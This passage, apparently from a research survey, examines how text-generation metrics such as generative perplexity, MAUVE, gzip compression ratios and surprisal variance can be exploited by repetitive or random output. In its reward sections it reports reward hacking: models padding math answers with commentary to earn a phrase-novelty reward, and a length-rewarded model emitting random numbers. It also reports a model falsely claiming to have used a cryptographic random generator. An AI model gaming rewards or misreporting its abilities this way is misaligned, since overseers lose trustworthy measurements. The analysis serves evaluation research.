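Periodic-400 needs about two and a half passes through its list to fill 1,024 positions. The first pass is hard to predict because the list has no grammar. From the 401st token on, the text exactly repeats what is already in the context, which makes it much easier to predict. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with repeated sentences, even strings of random tokens became much more predictable after one appearance.

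If a list has $k$ tokens, the average surprisal over $L$ positions is

$$\frac{k}{L}\,a+\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)b$$

where $a$ is the average surprisal in the first pass and $b$ the average afterwards. Franca and Tong don't report these two values, but $a=7.5$ and $b=0.05$ fit the result for Periodic-400. The first pass takes up 39% of the passage, so the average is 2.96 and the perplexity about 19.3, against the measured 19.6. For a list of 200 tokens, the same values give a perplexity of about 4.5, close to the lower end of the results for shorter lists. They also give 43.6 for Mirror, in which half of the tokens are new, and its measured score was 40.8. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that most of the advantage comes from copying.

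The score therefore depends mainly on how much of the passage is new. Halving the list from 400 tokens to 200 makes the text more repetitive and cuts the predicted perplexity by three quarters. Building such a generator requires no knowledge of GPT-2 Large beyond the fact that it, like other language models, can continue a pattern in its context.

### Random sequences of common phrases

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported a related weakness several years earlier. The researchers collected the most frequent four-token phrases in a set of Wikipedia articles, joined randomly chosen ones into 256-token passages, and measured the passages' perplexity under GPT-2 Large. Real Wikipedia paragraphs scored 25.6. Passages made from the 100 most frequent phrases scored 18.2, those from the top 50 scored 11.6, and those from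 the top 10 scored 4.5.

Incoherent text can score well partly because it contains common phrases, whose endings are easy to predict. When He and colleagues plotted the probability of every token, the high values were concentrated at the ends of the phrases. The start of a new phrase is hard to predict, but GPT-2 Large can easily complete a common phrase from the previous few tokens, even if the phrase has no connection with the one before.

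The other part is the generator's low entropy. A passage contains 64 phrases, each chosen from a bank of ten. Each choice has an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, spread over four tokens, so a scorer that used the generator's exact probabilities would have a perplexity of only 1.78. With a bank of 100 phrases, it would be 3.16. The bank of ten also repeats each phrase about six times per passage, which gives the scorer more to copy. The Phrase bank sampler scored much worse, at 60.7, probably because it draws about 205 phrases from a bank of 5,000 and seldom repeats one.

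Scoring with RoBERTa, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The corresponding perplexity was 2.99 for real paragraphs. Passages made from 10 or 50 phrases still scored lower, at 1.14 and 2.47, while those made from 100 scored higher, at 3.97. A simple count of repeated four-token sequences separated all three kinds of passage from real text.

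He and colleagues also found that a scorer can be biased towards text from models related to it. They trained small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text and had each one write continuations. Under the original GPT-2 Small, the small version's text had a perplexity of 21.1 and the large version's had 24.4. Under OPT-2.7B, a model from another family, the order was reversed, with 24.2 for the small version and 17.2 for the large one. Two research groups could therefore rank the same systems differently just because they chose different scorers.

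### How other judges rate the samplers

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced the measure of the same name in the table above. A program runs each human and generated text through a model, usually GPT-2 Large, and uses the model's internal representation of the last token as a summary of the text. It groups similar summaries into clusters and calculates what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts fall in each cluster. The score is based on divergences between the two sets of shares. Periodic-400 can't score well because its 1,024 copies of one passage all fall in the same cluster.

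All four samplers had MAUVE scores of 0.010 or less, while every trained system scored at least 0.307 on OpenWebText. But a score near zero doesn't prove that text is incoherent. On LM1B, a trained diffusion model called LangFlow scored 0.009, hardly better than the repeated list at 0.004, although its printed samples read roughly like news prose. Those samples lack the sentence markers found in the human text and in other trained systems' printed samples, which may explain the low score.

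MAUVE can also miss errors. He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in each Wikipedia paragraph with random ones. The score fell from 0.961 to 0.005 when the errors were at the end, but only to 0.898 when they were in the middle and 0.949 when they were at the start. These scores used GPT-2's representation of the last token, which mostly reflects the text just before it. With RoBERTa instead, errors at the start cut the score from 0.969 to 0.037. The score also depends on the number of samples. All the trained systems that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024.

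Franca and Tong also had four language models compare pairs of passages with the sources hidden. Each judge could prefer one passage, call both good or call both bad, and it saw every pair in both orders. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Nemotron-3-Ultra, which picked a winner most often, gave human text 2553, Plaid 2026, the autoregressive baseline 1681 and Periodic-400 679. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano also placed all four samplers below all 12 trained systems. MiniMax-M3 did not, but it called both passages good or both bad in 93% of comparisons, so its ratings contain little information.

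The study with human readers left out the samplers on the ground that their incoherence is obvious, so it can't confirm these verdicts on them. Nine people compared 35-word openings from the trained systems and from human text, making 300 usable choices. Human text came third, behind two diffusion models, ELF-M and Plaid. Each source took part in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so its share of wins has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Openings this short also can't show whether a passage stays on its subject. The readers' rankings agreed moderately with Nemotron's (rank correlation 0.67), which is some reason to trust Nemotron as a judge of trained systems.

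### Rounding errors that improved scores

The samplers exploit this weakness deliberately, but published systems have also benefited from it by accident. Several papers had reported that masked diffusion models, which start from hidden tokens, beat autoregressive models on generative perplexity when given enough sampling steps. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this advantage to rounding in the sampling code.

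To choose among options with probabilities $\pi_i$, the code draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each option and picks the option with the highest value of

$$\log\pi_i+g_i,\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

With exact arithmetic, each option wins with probability $\pi_i$. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, so $g_i$ can't exceed 16.64. In the 64-bit format, the limit is 36.74.

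The lower maximum of $g_i$ matters in masked diffusion because most hidden positions stay hidden at any given step. In the first of 2,048 equal steps, a position has a 1 in 2,048 chance of receiving a token. If the model gives a rare word a probability of 1 in 10,000, the word's chance at this step is about 1 in 20 million, a log-probability of -16.8. Adding even the largest possible $g_i$ leaves the total slightly below zero, so the word can be chosen only if the noise for staying hidden is low. This favors common words over rare ones, much as a lower temperature does.

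Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the sampling code. They generated eight passages in 2,048 steps with each version:

| Arithmetic | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit imposed | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Eight passages is a small sample, but the third row is strong evidence because restoring only the limit brought the effect back. The problem worsened with more steps. At about 50,000 steps, generative perplexity fell below 15, and one passage consisted largely of the word *lane*. With 64-bit sampling, all the models had a unigram entropy between 5.60 and 5.70. The masked diffusion models then had a generative perplexity of around 100, while the autoregressive model's was below 40.

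Some later work has adopted the correction, including *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, which uses 64-bit sampling and plots generative perplexity against entropy. But extra sampling steps can also improve the score in cases where no one has attributed the improvement to rounding. When Franca and Tong increased the number of steps for two newer diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B, the models' generative perplexity eventually became better than that of human text, while by another measure their output moved further from human writing. CoBit-M's samples became more like one another, and ELF-B repeated itself more within each sample.

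### Small entropy differences that reorder models

Much smaller losses of variety can change a ranking. If $h$ is the generator's entropy per token and $d$ is its divergence from the scorer per token, generative perplexity is $e^{h+d}$. Lowering $h$ by 0.1 while $d$ stays the same improves the score by about 10%, and lowering it by 0.3 improves it by 26%, although the generator is no closer to the scorer.

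The drop in unigram entropy can understate the drop in generative perplexity. In the precision experiment, unigram entropy fell by 0.49. By this formula, that would reduce generative perplexity by a factor of 1.6, but it fell by a factor of four. The text may have lost variety in its phrases and word order, which unigram entropy doesn't measure, or it may have moved closer to what GPT-2 Large predicts.

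Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at several sampling temperatures. The models' ranking changed with the combination of temperatures, even though no model's unigram entropy suggested degenerate text. With 128 steps, for example, lowering MDLM's temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 reduced its unigram entropy from 5.67 to 5.33, and both values are normal for human text. The researchers describe the entropy differences between models as about 0.3, but in one combination with eight steps the difference was 0.82, so some of the reversals may have come from larger differences.

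Their remedy is to run each model at a range of temperatures and plot generative perplexity against entropy. If two generators have the same entropy, the one with the lower generative perplexity must diverge less from the scorer, because entropy is the only other term in the sum. A model whose curve is lower at every entropy is closer to the scorer throughout, which is a stronger result than a lower generative perplexity at one temperature.

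A curve doesn't always show that one model is best. Among the three models, Duo did best when they matched the entropy of human text, and CANDI when they matched its perplexity. Researchers also need to agree on the entropy of human text. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* gives 5.60 to 5.70 as the typical range for OpenWebText, whereas Pynadath and colleagues measured an average of 5.43, close to Franca and Tong's 5.48. Comparing models at 5.65 therefore means comparing text with a more varied vocabulary than people usually use.

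### What matched comparisons can still show

Comparing generative perplexity at matched entropy can show when an improvement comes only from a lower temperature. It can also support a finding that other measures confirm. In Franca and Tong's comparison, the autoregressive baseline and MDLM had similar unigram entropies, 5.58 and 5.64, but their generative perplexities were 35.3 and 110.5. The baseline also did better on MAUVE and with Nemotron, so its advantage is probably real.

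Generative perplexity is more informative when nobody is trying to exploit it. Among the 12 trained systems, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's. Adding the four samplers reduced the correlation to 0.46. For ordinary systems, low generative perplexity is a reasonable sign of fluent passages, at least according to one capable language model's ratings. It is a much weaker sign that a system covers the full range of human writing.

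The argument for matched comparisons also assumes that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as their entropy over whole texts, which can be false. The formula contains the whole-text entropy, but researchers match unigram entropy, which they can measure. Pynadath and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that unigram entropy approximates the average variety at each position, which sets an upper limit on the generator's entropy per token. But the generator with the smaller upper limit can still have the higher entropy, and the approximation fails completely for Periodic-400, which has a unigram entropy of 5.93 and a generator entropy of zero.

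Comparing generative perplexity at matched unigram entropy can mislead for trained systems too. CoBit-M and Duo have nearly equal unigram entropies (5.39 and 5.43), and CoBit-M's generative perplexity is much lower (19.3 compared with 90.8), so this comparison would strongly favour CoBit-M. Yet CoBit-M scored only 0.307 on MAUVE, about half of Duo's 0.609. The average overlap between pairs of its samples, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.545, compared with 0.044 for Duo. CoBit-M was repeatedly producing similar passages, which unigram entropy can't detect.

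## Compressibility and diversity measures: from repetition to random strings

A file compressor can detect repeated passages that unigram entropy misses, because it takes word order into account. It can also process a whole collection of outputs as one file, which lets it detect phrases that recur across outputs. Compression is therefore a good way to detect loops, but it is a poor target for training or selection, because the most compressible text is a loop and the least compressible is noise. Counts of different phrases, such as distinct-n, are also highest for noise.

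### How gzip shortens a file

gzip works in two stages. The first replaces repeated strings of at least three characters with pointers, such as "go back 12 characters and copy 9", which can reach back 32,768 characters. The second stage, Huffman coding, gives short codes to common characters and pointers and longer codes to rare ones.

Suppose a file consists of "the cat sat " (12 characters, including the final space) repeated 1,000 times. gzip stores the first copy letter by letter and then uses pointers that go back 12 characters. Each pointer can copy up to 258 characters, because the copying can continue into text that has just been copied, so 47 pointers cover the other 11,988 characters. The file shrinks from 12,000 characters to roughly 100, a compression ratio of about 120.

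Random lowercase letters contain almost nothing to copy, but they still shrink a little. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits per character, while a choice among 26 equally likely letters carries only

$$\log_2 26\approx 4.70\text{ bits}$$

so on average no compressor can achieve a ratio above $8/4.70\approx1.70$. gzip comes close. Huffman codes are a whole number of bits long, so six of the letters get 4 bits and the other twenty get 5. The average is 4.77 bits and the ratio about 1.68.

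The journalists' news summaries in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* had a compression ratio of 2.277. Random letters have a ratio well below that, so they score better if a low ratio counts as good.

### Kolmogorov complexity

gzip can exploit only exact repeats and uneven character frequencies. A million digits of π offer hardly any of either, so gzip saves only what follows from there being ten digits instead of 256 possible characters, a ratio of at most 2.41. Yet a short program can print all million digits. Kolmogorov complexity captures this kind of regularity too. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a string $x$ and then stops:

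$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

Here $U$ is a computer that can run any program, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The choice of programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

For a repeated phrase, the program contains the phrase, a count and an instruction to repeat. The count takes about 10 bits for a thousand copies and about 20 for a million, so extra copies add almost nothing to the program's length. gzip needs a new pointer for every 258 characters, which limits its compression ratio to about 1,030 however long the repetition continues.

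No program can calculate $K(x)$ for every string. Trying all programs in order of length doesn't work, because some never stop and there is no general test for which ones. A real compressor therefore gives only an upper limit on $K(x)$, which is the size of the compressed file plus that of the program that unpacks it.

### Why almost every string is noise

A counting argument shows how rare compressible strings are. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. To shorten one by 10 bits or more, a compressor must give it a description of at most $n-10$ bits, and the number of such descriptions is

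$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{\,n-10}=2^{\,n-9}-1$$

Each description can stand for only one string, because otherwise the original could not be recovered. Any given method can therefore shorten fewer than 1 in 512 strings (a share of $2^{-9}$) by 10 bits or more.

The share falls very quickly for larger savings. A text of 1,000 characters is 8,000 bits. If it compresses to 400 characters, roughly the ratio for much ordinary prose in a large file, it is one of fewer than $2^{3201}$ strings out of $2^{8000}$, less than one in $10^{1444}$. Searching for text that is hard to compress leads away from this group and towards the other strings, nearly all of which are noise. The measure does not score the few that someone might want to read any higher than the rest.

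Two strings can be equally probable but differ in compressibility. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares 1001011100 with 0101010101. A fair coin produces each with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a scorer that assumes fair coin flips gives them the same score. The second string repeats 01, and a longer string with this pattern would have a much lower Kolmogorov complexity than a string of the same length without a pattern.

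### Compressing given data

A compression score is much harder to exploit when the model has to compress data that someone else supplies. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave language models short sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that would print each one. Some sequences encoded Wikipedia text, recorded speech or human DNA, and others came from randomly generated programs. The paper claims that the metric "cannot be gamed". A program that prints the wrong sequence earns no credit, and one that contains the whole sequence saves no space.

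A generator that chose its own data could simply supply a loop or noise.

A low score on the test shows inability, and the models often scored low. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote correct programs for 54.2% of the 128-byte Wikipedia excerpts, and those programs were on average 1.94 times as large as gzip's version of the data. The researchers also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a million artificial sequences paired with programs. It wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new sequences of the same kind, at about half the size of gzip's output, but for almost none of the Wikipedia excerpts.

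Some compression scores can still mislead when the data is fixed. Yoran and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on artificial data or with reinforcement learning could memorise solutions. Another of their comparisons compresses the data using a language model's probabilities but doesn't count the size of the model, even though the model is needed to decompress the file. Under that rule, a model that had memorised Wikipedia would appear to compress it very well.

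### Compression ratios of human and machine text

Most studies find that machine text is more compressible than human text, but length affects the ratio so much that comparisons that ignore it can give almost any result. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* had six models summarise 500 news articles. It joined all the texts from each source into one file before compressing them, so phrases that recurred across summaries raised the ratio.

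| Text | Average length | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.615 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.724 |
| Mistral summaries | 115 | 2.499 |
| Llama-2 summaries | 107 | 2.543 |
| StableBeluga summaries | 91 | 2.452 |
| First three sentences of the articles | 76 | 2.369 |
| FlanT5 summaries | 64 | 2.453 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.361 |
| Journalists' summaries | 52 | 2.277 |

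Longer texts generally have higher compression ratios, so the gap between StableLM's summaries and the journalists' is weak evidence that StableLM's are less varied. But FlanT5's summaries were more compressible than the openings of the articles despite being shorter, so length can't explain that difference. When the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest, the models' summaries were still more compressible, and so less varied, than the journalists'. These models are now old, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, was the closest to the journalists.

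*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) controls for length by comparing human and machine continuations of the same openings, all between 466 and 489 words long. The machine text, from GPT-4o and several Llama 3.1 models, was more compressible on average. The difference grew with length, and after about 20 sentences the machine text became steadily more compressible while the human text stayed level.

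The GPT texts used a comparatively varied vocabulary, so word counts alone would have suggested that they were less repetitive. Hadad and colleagues attribute their extra compressibility to recurring structure. They also made 479-word documents by drawing words at random from the vocabulary of the whole collection. These were much less compressible than the human or machine texts, especially when every word was equally likely to be drawn. Ranking the documents by how little they compress would therefore put the random word lists first.

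The same team found a smaller difference in encyclopedia articles. It compared 9,279 Wikipedia pages with the versions in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model rewrites and expands. The Grokipedia versions were more compressible at around 50 sentences, but the gap narrowed towards 500 sentences. The model mostly rewrites the beginnings of pages, so later parts contain more of the human text.

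Short social media posts gave the opposite result. Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were slightly less compressible than human posts on Reddit. Short posts leave little room for repeated structure, and Hadad and colleagues suggest that instructions to write casually may also have made the agents' style more irregular.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, also found machine text less compressible. In 200 samples from a collection used to test detectors of machine text, human writing had a compression ratio of about 1.85 and machine writing about 1.70. These ratios are lower than those for the news summaries, presumably because the researchers compressed each text separately, so gzip had no earlier text to copy from at the start of each file.

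That also makes the result sensitive to length, and the paper doesn't report controlling for it. The human texts in its larger comparison contained 61.6 verbs on average and the machine texts 50.2, so the machine texts were probably shorter, which would lower their ratio. Most of the collection's machine text comes from BLOOMZ, an open model from 2022. The result is therefore weak evidence about current models and doesn't refute the studies that matched lengths.

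Creanga and Dinu also measured perplexity under GPT-2, which was lower for the machine text (30.2) than for the human text (40.0). The machine text was easier for a language model to predict but harder for gzip to compress. Both results are possible because gzip, unlike a language model, starts each file with no information about English. A language model can predict most of the Declaration of Independence from memory, while gzip compresses it about as well as any other prose of that period. A text that uses many different words, each predictable in context, scores low on both perplexity and compression ratio.

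### Rewarding new phrases

The best evidence on what happens when a language model trains on a diversity measure comes from mathematics. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce DARLING, a method meant to stop reinforcement learning from making a model's answers all alike. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the other seven. They tried two such measures.

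One counts phrases. It is the share of an answer's four-token sequences that occur in none of the other answers:

$$\frac{\text{number of different four-token sequences found only in this answer}}{\text{number of all four-token sequences in this answer}}$$

The other, which DARLING uses by default, depends on meaning. A trained classifier judges whether two answers say the same thing, or whether two mathematical solutions take the same approach. An answer's score is the share of the other answers that the classifier judges different from it.

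The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems, giving correct answers a quality score of 1 and wrong answers 0. The table shows averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Reward | Correct on one attempt | At least one of 128 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.32% | 50.17% |
| Correctness only | 23.40% | 53.42% |
| Correctness × new phrases | 22.49% | 54.46% |
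| Correctness × different approach | 26.91% | 61.04% |

Random strings would score best if only new phrases counted, but they get no reward here because the answer has to be correct. The model instead added new phrases without changing the answer, often by writing in other languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. In one example, it gave its final answer, 8, then discussed which parts had been tough, what it had learned and what similar problems it expected.

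Suppose a correct solution has 200 four-token sequences, 60 of which appear in no other answer, so its novelty score is 0.30. If the model adds 200 tokens of commentary that no other answer contains, the score rises to $260/400=0.65$. This more than doubles the reward without changing the mathematics.

The drop in average accuracy from 23.40% to 22.49% is small, and three of the four problem sets have only 30 problems each. The fourth, OlympiadBench, has 675, and accuracy on it fell from 42.27% to 40.03%. The printed commentary is better evidence of an exploit than the averages. The phrase reward also slightly raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, so some of the variety it produced may have been useful.

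Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user requests, using a separate reward model to score quality. Training for quality alone barely changed distinct-4, which fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. But on prompts that invite varied answers, the number of answers with different meanings fell from 5.28 to 2.08. With the phrase reward, distinct-4 rose to 95.6%, higher than before training, but the number of different meanings reached only 3.59, so distinct-4 alone would wrongly suggest that the model had become more varied than the original.

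The phrase reward did no obvious harm to quality on these requests. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model 53.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% after training for quality alone. Most of that gain came from another change in the same run, which left out a step that rescales rewards. Leaving out that step without any diversity reward gave 52.6%.

Measuring meaning worked much better. DARLING raised the number of different meanings to 5.49, but the classifiers in its reward and its evaluation were trained on the same human judgments, so the evaluation may favour the method. The mathematics results don't have this problem, because they are scored against an answer key.

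Some of the printed answers also suggest that a model can satisfy the classifier without offering much real variety. When a user asked for one online shop and no explanation, the larger Llama model trained with DARLING gave long reasons, and two of its four answers recommended the same shop for different reasons. Li and colleagues count these two as meaningfully different. When asked to pick a number, the model chose 53 in two of four attempts, and three answers included a claim to have used a cryptographic random number generator, which a model that only writes text does not have. Still, the answers did become more varied, since the model had given 53 every time before training.

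### Entropy bonuses and length targets

Another way to encourage variety is to reward entropy directly. The confidence rewards in the earlier experiments made low entropy pay, and an entropy bonus does the reverse. If a bonus of strength $\lambda$ applies to the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts, training aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)+\lambda H(\pi)$$

and the best possible model is

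$$\pi^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Texts with the same reward get the same probability, whether or not they make sense. This is a problem because useless texts greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose one good text has a reward of 1 and a million useless texts have a reward of 0. With $\lambda=0.05$, the good text has a weight of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and gets 99.8% of the probability. With $\lambda=0.1$, its weight is only about 22,000 and its probability is 2.2%.

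The two sides balance when $\lambda=1/\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of useless texts. For 100-token texts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\ln N$ is about 1,082, so noise outweighs useful text unless $\lambda$ is below about 0.0009. Real training is less fragile because the model starts with almost no probability on noise and training stops long before reaching the best possible model. But even a weak bonus can favour random text wherever the reward doesn't depend on what the model writes, such as after the final answer to a mathematics problem.

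There is less direct evidence on entropy bonuses than there is theory. Li and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that even simple entropy regularisation is hard to get right, but don't test this themselves.

A small experiment shows that random text can also appear when nobody rewards variety. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, an undated blog post, describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was the negative distance from that length:

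$$r=-\,|\,20-\text{length}\,|$$

The reward doesn't depend on the summary's content, so any 20 characters would have received a perfect score. Instead, the model soon began to fill its whole output limit with random numbers. Each 256-character output scored −236, a very poor result.

Training favours outputs that score above the average of the eight for each prompt, so the model stopped improving once all eight had the same length. This is better described as a collapse than as reward hacking, Mukherjee's term, because the random numbers did badly on the reward. The result comes from a single run with a small model and a very weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$). Mukherjee suggests a stronger penalty, a shorter output limit or a judge that penalises incoherent text.

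### Rewarding file size in images

No published experiment appears to have used a compression score as the reward for training a language model to write text. *Seq2Seq2Seq* (2026) comes close, because it uses reinforcement learning to train T5, an older language model, to compress data. But the aim is lossless compression of existing data, so the model can't improve its score by choosing easier data.

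The nearest test comes from image generation. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded an image model based on the JPEG file size of its pictures, favoring small files in one run and large files in another. Every picture was 512 by 512 pixels, so the file size depended only on the content. They chose file size because it is easy to calculate but hard to request in a prompt, since captions rarely mention it.

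JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and describes each as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. A block of plain sky takes far fewer numbers to describe than a block of random dots. The model smoothed its pictures and removed their backgrounds when it was rewarded for small files, and added fine-grained noise when it was rewarded for large ones.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) found the same effect with a different training method when it rewarded large files. It used a differentiable version of JPEG compression, so the effect of changes to the image model on the reward could be calculated directly. Too much training produced images with a strong fine texture that no longer showed their intended subjects.

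The results match what we would expect of text from the counting argument, with plain backgrounds in place of loops and visual noise in place of random letters. But the comparison is loose, because a picture can lose its background and still show a recognisable dog, while a sentence missing most of its words is usually useless. JPEG also discards fine detail, and gzip does not. The models in these experiments also did what the researchers asked, since nobody had proposed file size as a measure of a picture's quality.

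### Measures of structure

Good writing lies between the two extremes, so a better measure would give low scores to both repetitive text and random strings. Mathematicians have proposed several such measures.

Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s, measures how long a string's shortest and nearly shortest programs take to run. Repetitive text has low depth because a short program can generate it quickly. A random string also has low depth because its shortest program mostly just contains the string, so it finishes quickly too. A string is deep if all its shortest and nearly shortest programs take a long time to run. Nobody can calculate logical depth exactly, because that would require knowing how long the shortest program is. High depth also doesn't make a string readable, since the final state of a long simulation might be deep but mean nothing to a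 reader.

Sophistication separates the pattern in a string from its random details. In the version that Finzi and colleagues describe, one looks for the simplest set $S$ in which the string $x$ is an ordinary member:

$$\mathrm{nsoph}_c(x)=\min_S\{K(S): K(x\mid S)>\log|S|-c\}$$

$K(S)$ is the length of the shortest description of the set. $K(x\mid S)$ is the number of bits needed to pick out $x$ once the set is known, and the condition requires that no shortcut save more than $c$ of them. For a loop, the set can contain just the loop, and for a random string of 1,000 bits, it can contain all strings of 1,000 bits. Both sets are easy to describe, so both strings score low. A string scores high only if it isn't an ordinary member of any simple set.

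Such strings exist, but nobody can prove that any particular string is one of them. By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, any given system of mathematical proof has a limit, and it can't prove that a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity is above that limit. Finzi and colleagues put the limit at no more than a few thousand in typical cases. A string with high sophistication also has high Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies to proofs of sophistication. No proof could therefore show that a long novel has more structure than a few pages could hold.

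Sophistication also allows unlimited computing time, which can make complicated things look simple. For example, the output of a good encryption program looks random to anyone without the key. With unlimited time, a short program and its key are enough to describe that output, though no real reader could discover them.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity to deal with this problem. It measures how much structure someone with limited computing time can extract from data. Among all the probabilistic models $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, one picks the model that minimises the total length of the description:

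$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The first term is the length of the model's program and the second is the average number of bits still needed for the data $X$ once the model is known. Epiplexity is the first term for the best model, $|P^*|$, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. An invented example with a million bits of each kind of data shows how they divide:

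| Data | Best model | Epiplexity | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase repeated | repeats the phrase | 200 | 0 |
| English prose | knows vocabulary and grammar | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| Coin flips | treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Including the 50,000-bit English model gives a smaller total because it shortens the encoding of the data by 650,000 bits. It wouldn't shorten the encoding of coin flips, so the shorter program gives the smaller total for them. Noise and loops therefore both have low epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure random number generator also has low epiplexity. This output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an ordinary compressor can't shorten it.

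Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so the researchers train neural networks on the data instead. The simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final value, where loss is the average surprisal of each new token. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits to 4 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is three million bits. On noise the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On a loop it falls to almost nothing within perhaps a hundred tokens, so the area is about 500 bits. A more rigorous method trains a second network on the output of the first, and the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

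Epiplexity would be hard to use as a score for single texts. It is defined for a source of data, and in practice $X$ is an entire dataset. One essay gives a network very little to learn from. Estimating epiplexity requires training networks, which takes vastly more computation than running gzip, and the result depends on the computing budget. For typical datasets, epiplexity is orders of magnitude smaller than the random part, so it may be hard to measure accurately.

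A high epiplexity score wouldn't guarantee useful text either. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. They propose using it to choose training data, and report that it helps explain why training on some datasets prepares models better for unfamiliar tasks.

A generator rewarded for epiplexity could probably exploit the measure. The paper argues that simple rules can produce learnable structure through computation alone, as in Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells on a grid move and collide. A network could learn a lot from pages of such grids, which are neither repetitive nor random, but they would be useless as a response to a request for an essay.

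## Variance and readability measures: how even text becomes flat

Compression and phrase counts can detect repetitive text, but prose that repeats nothing can still be tedious if every sentence has the same pace. A system that chooses words to score well on surprisal variance or readability can produce such prose. Both measures rest on reasonable ideas about what makes language easy to follow, but they become unreliable when used this way.

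### Uniform information density

The uniform information density hypothesis holds that, when grammar allows several ways of saying the same thing, speakers prefer the one that spreads information most evenly. *A Cognitive Regularizer for Language Modeling* (Wei, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) illustrates this with "My boss confirmed that we are crazy", in which the word *that* is optional.

Suppose that a clause follows "My boss confirmed" one time in eight, and that one such clause in eight begins with *we*. If the speaker leaves out *that*, the word *we* marks both the start of the clause and its subject, so its probability is 1/64 and its surprisal is 6 bits. If the speaker includes *that*, the two words carry 3 bits each, and the listener receives the same amount of information without a peak. In "My boss thinks I am crazy", the first word of the clause is easier to predict, so *that* is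 less useful, and many speakers omit it.

One proposed reason for avoiding peaks in surprisal is that mental effort grows faster than surprisal. If effort grew with the square of surprisal, one 6-bit word would take 36 units of effort, while two 3-bit words would take only 18 in total. If effort were proportional to surprisal, both versions would take the same effort. *Thesis proposal* (Jon, 2024), a plan for research on machine translation, cites a large recent study as strong evidence that effort is proportional to surprisal, which weakens this argument for even text. Another argument, that a listener can take in only so much information at once, doesn't depend on how effort grows.

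The hypothesis applies only when the sentences being compared have the same grammar and content, as Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) stress in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*. In translation, the source text roughly ensures this. But when the model also determines the content, it can lower the variance just by including less of it.

### What variance can't distinguish

Four short sequences of surprisals show how little the variance reveals about a text. The last column gives one kind of text that could produce each.

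| Surprisals in bits | Mean | Variance | Possible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | prose in which each word is moderately predictable |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | a perfect loop |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | random draws from 64 equally likely words |
| 0, 6, 0, 6 | 3 | 9 | random words alternating with obvious ones |

A penalty on variance gives the first three equally good scores. Adding a reward for low mean surprisal would rule out the random draws but rank the loop first.

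Rewarding high variance instead doesn't help. A program could draw a word at random from a list of $N$ equally likely words, write it twice and then draw another. Once the scorer has picked up the pattern, the first copy of each word has a surprisal of $\log_2 N$ bits and the second has almost none. The variance is then

$$\frac{(\log_2 N)^2}{4}$$

which is 9 for a list of 64 words and 64 for a list of 65,536. Asking for the same variance as human writing wouldn't rule out this text either, because the program could choose a list of the right length.

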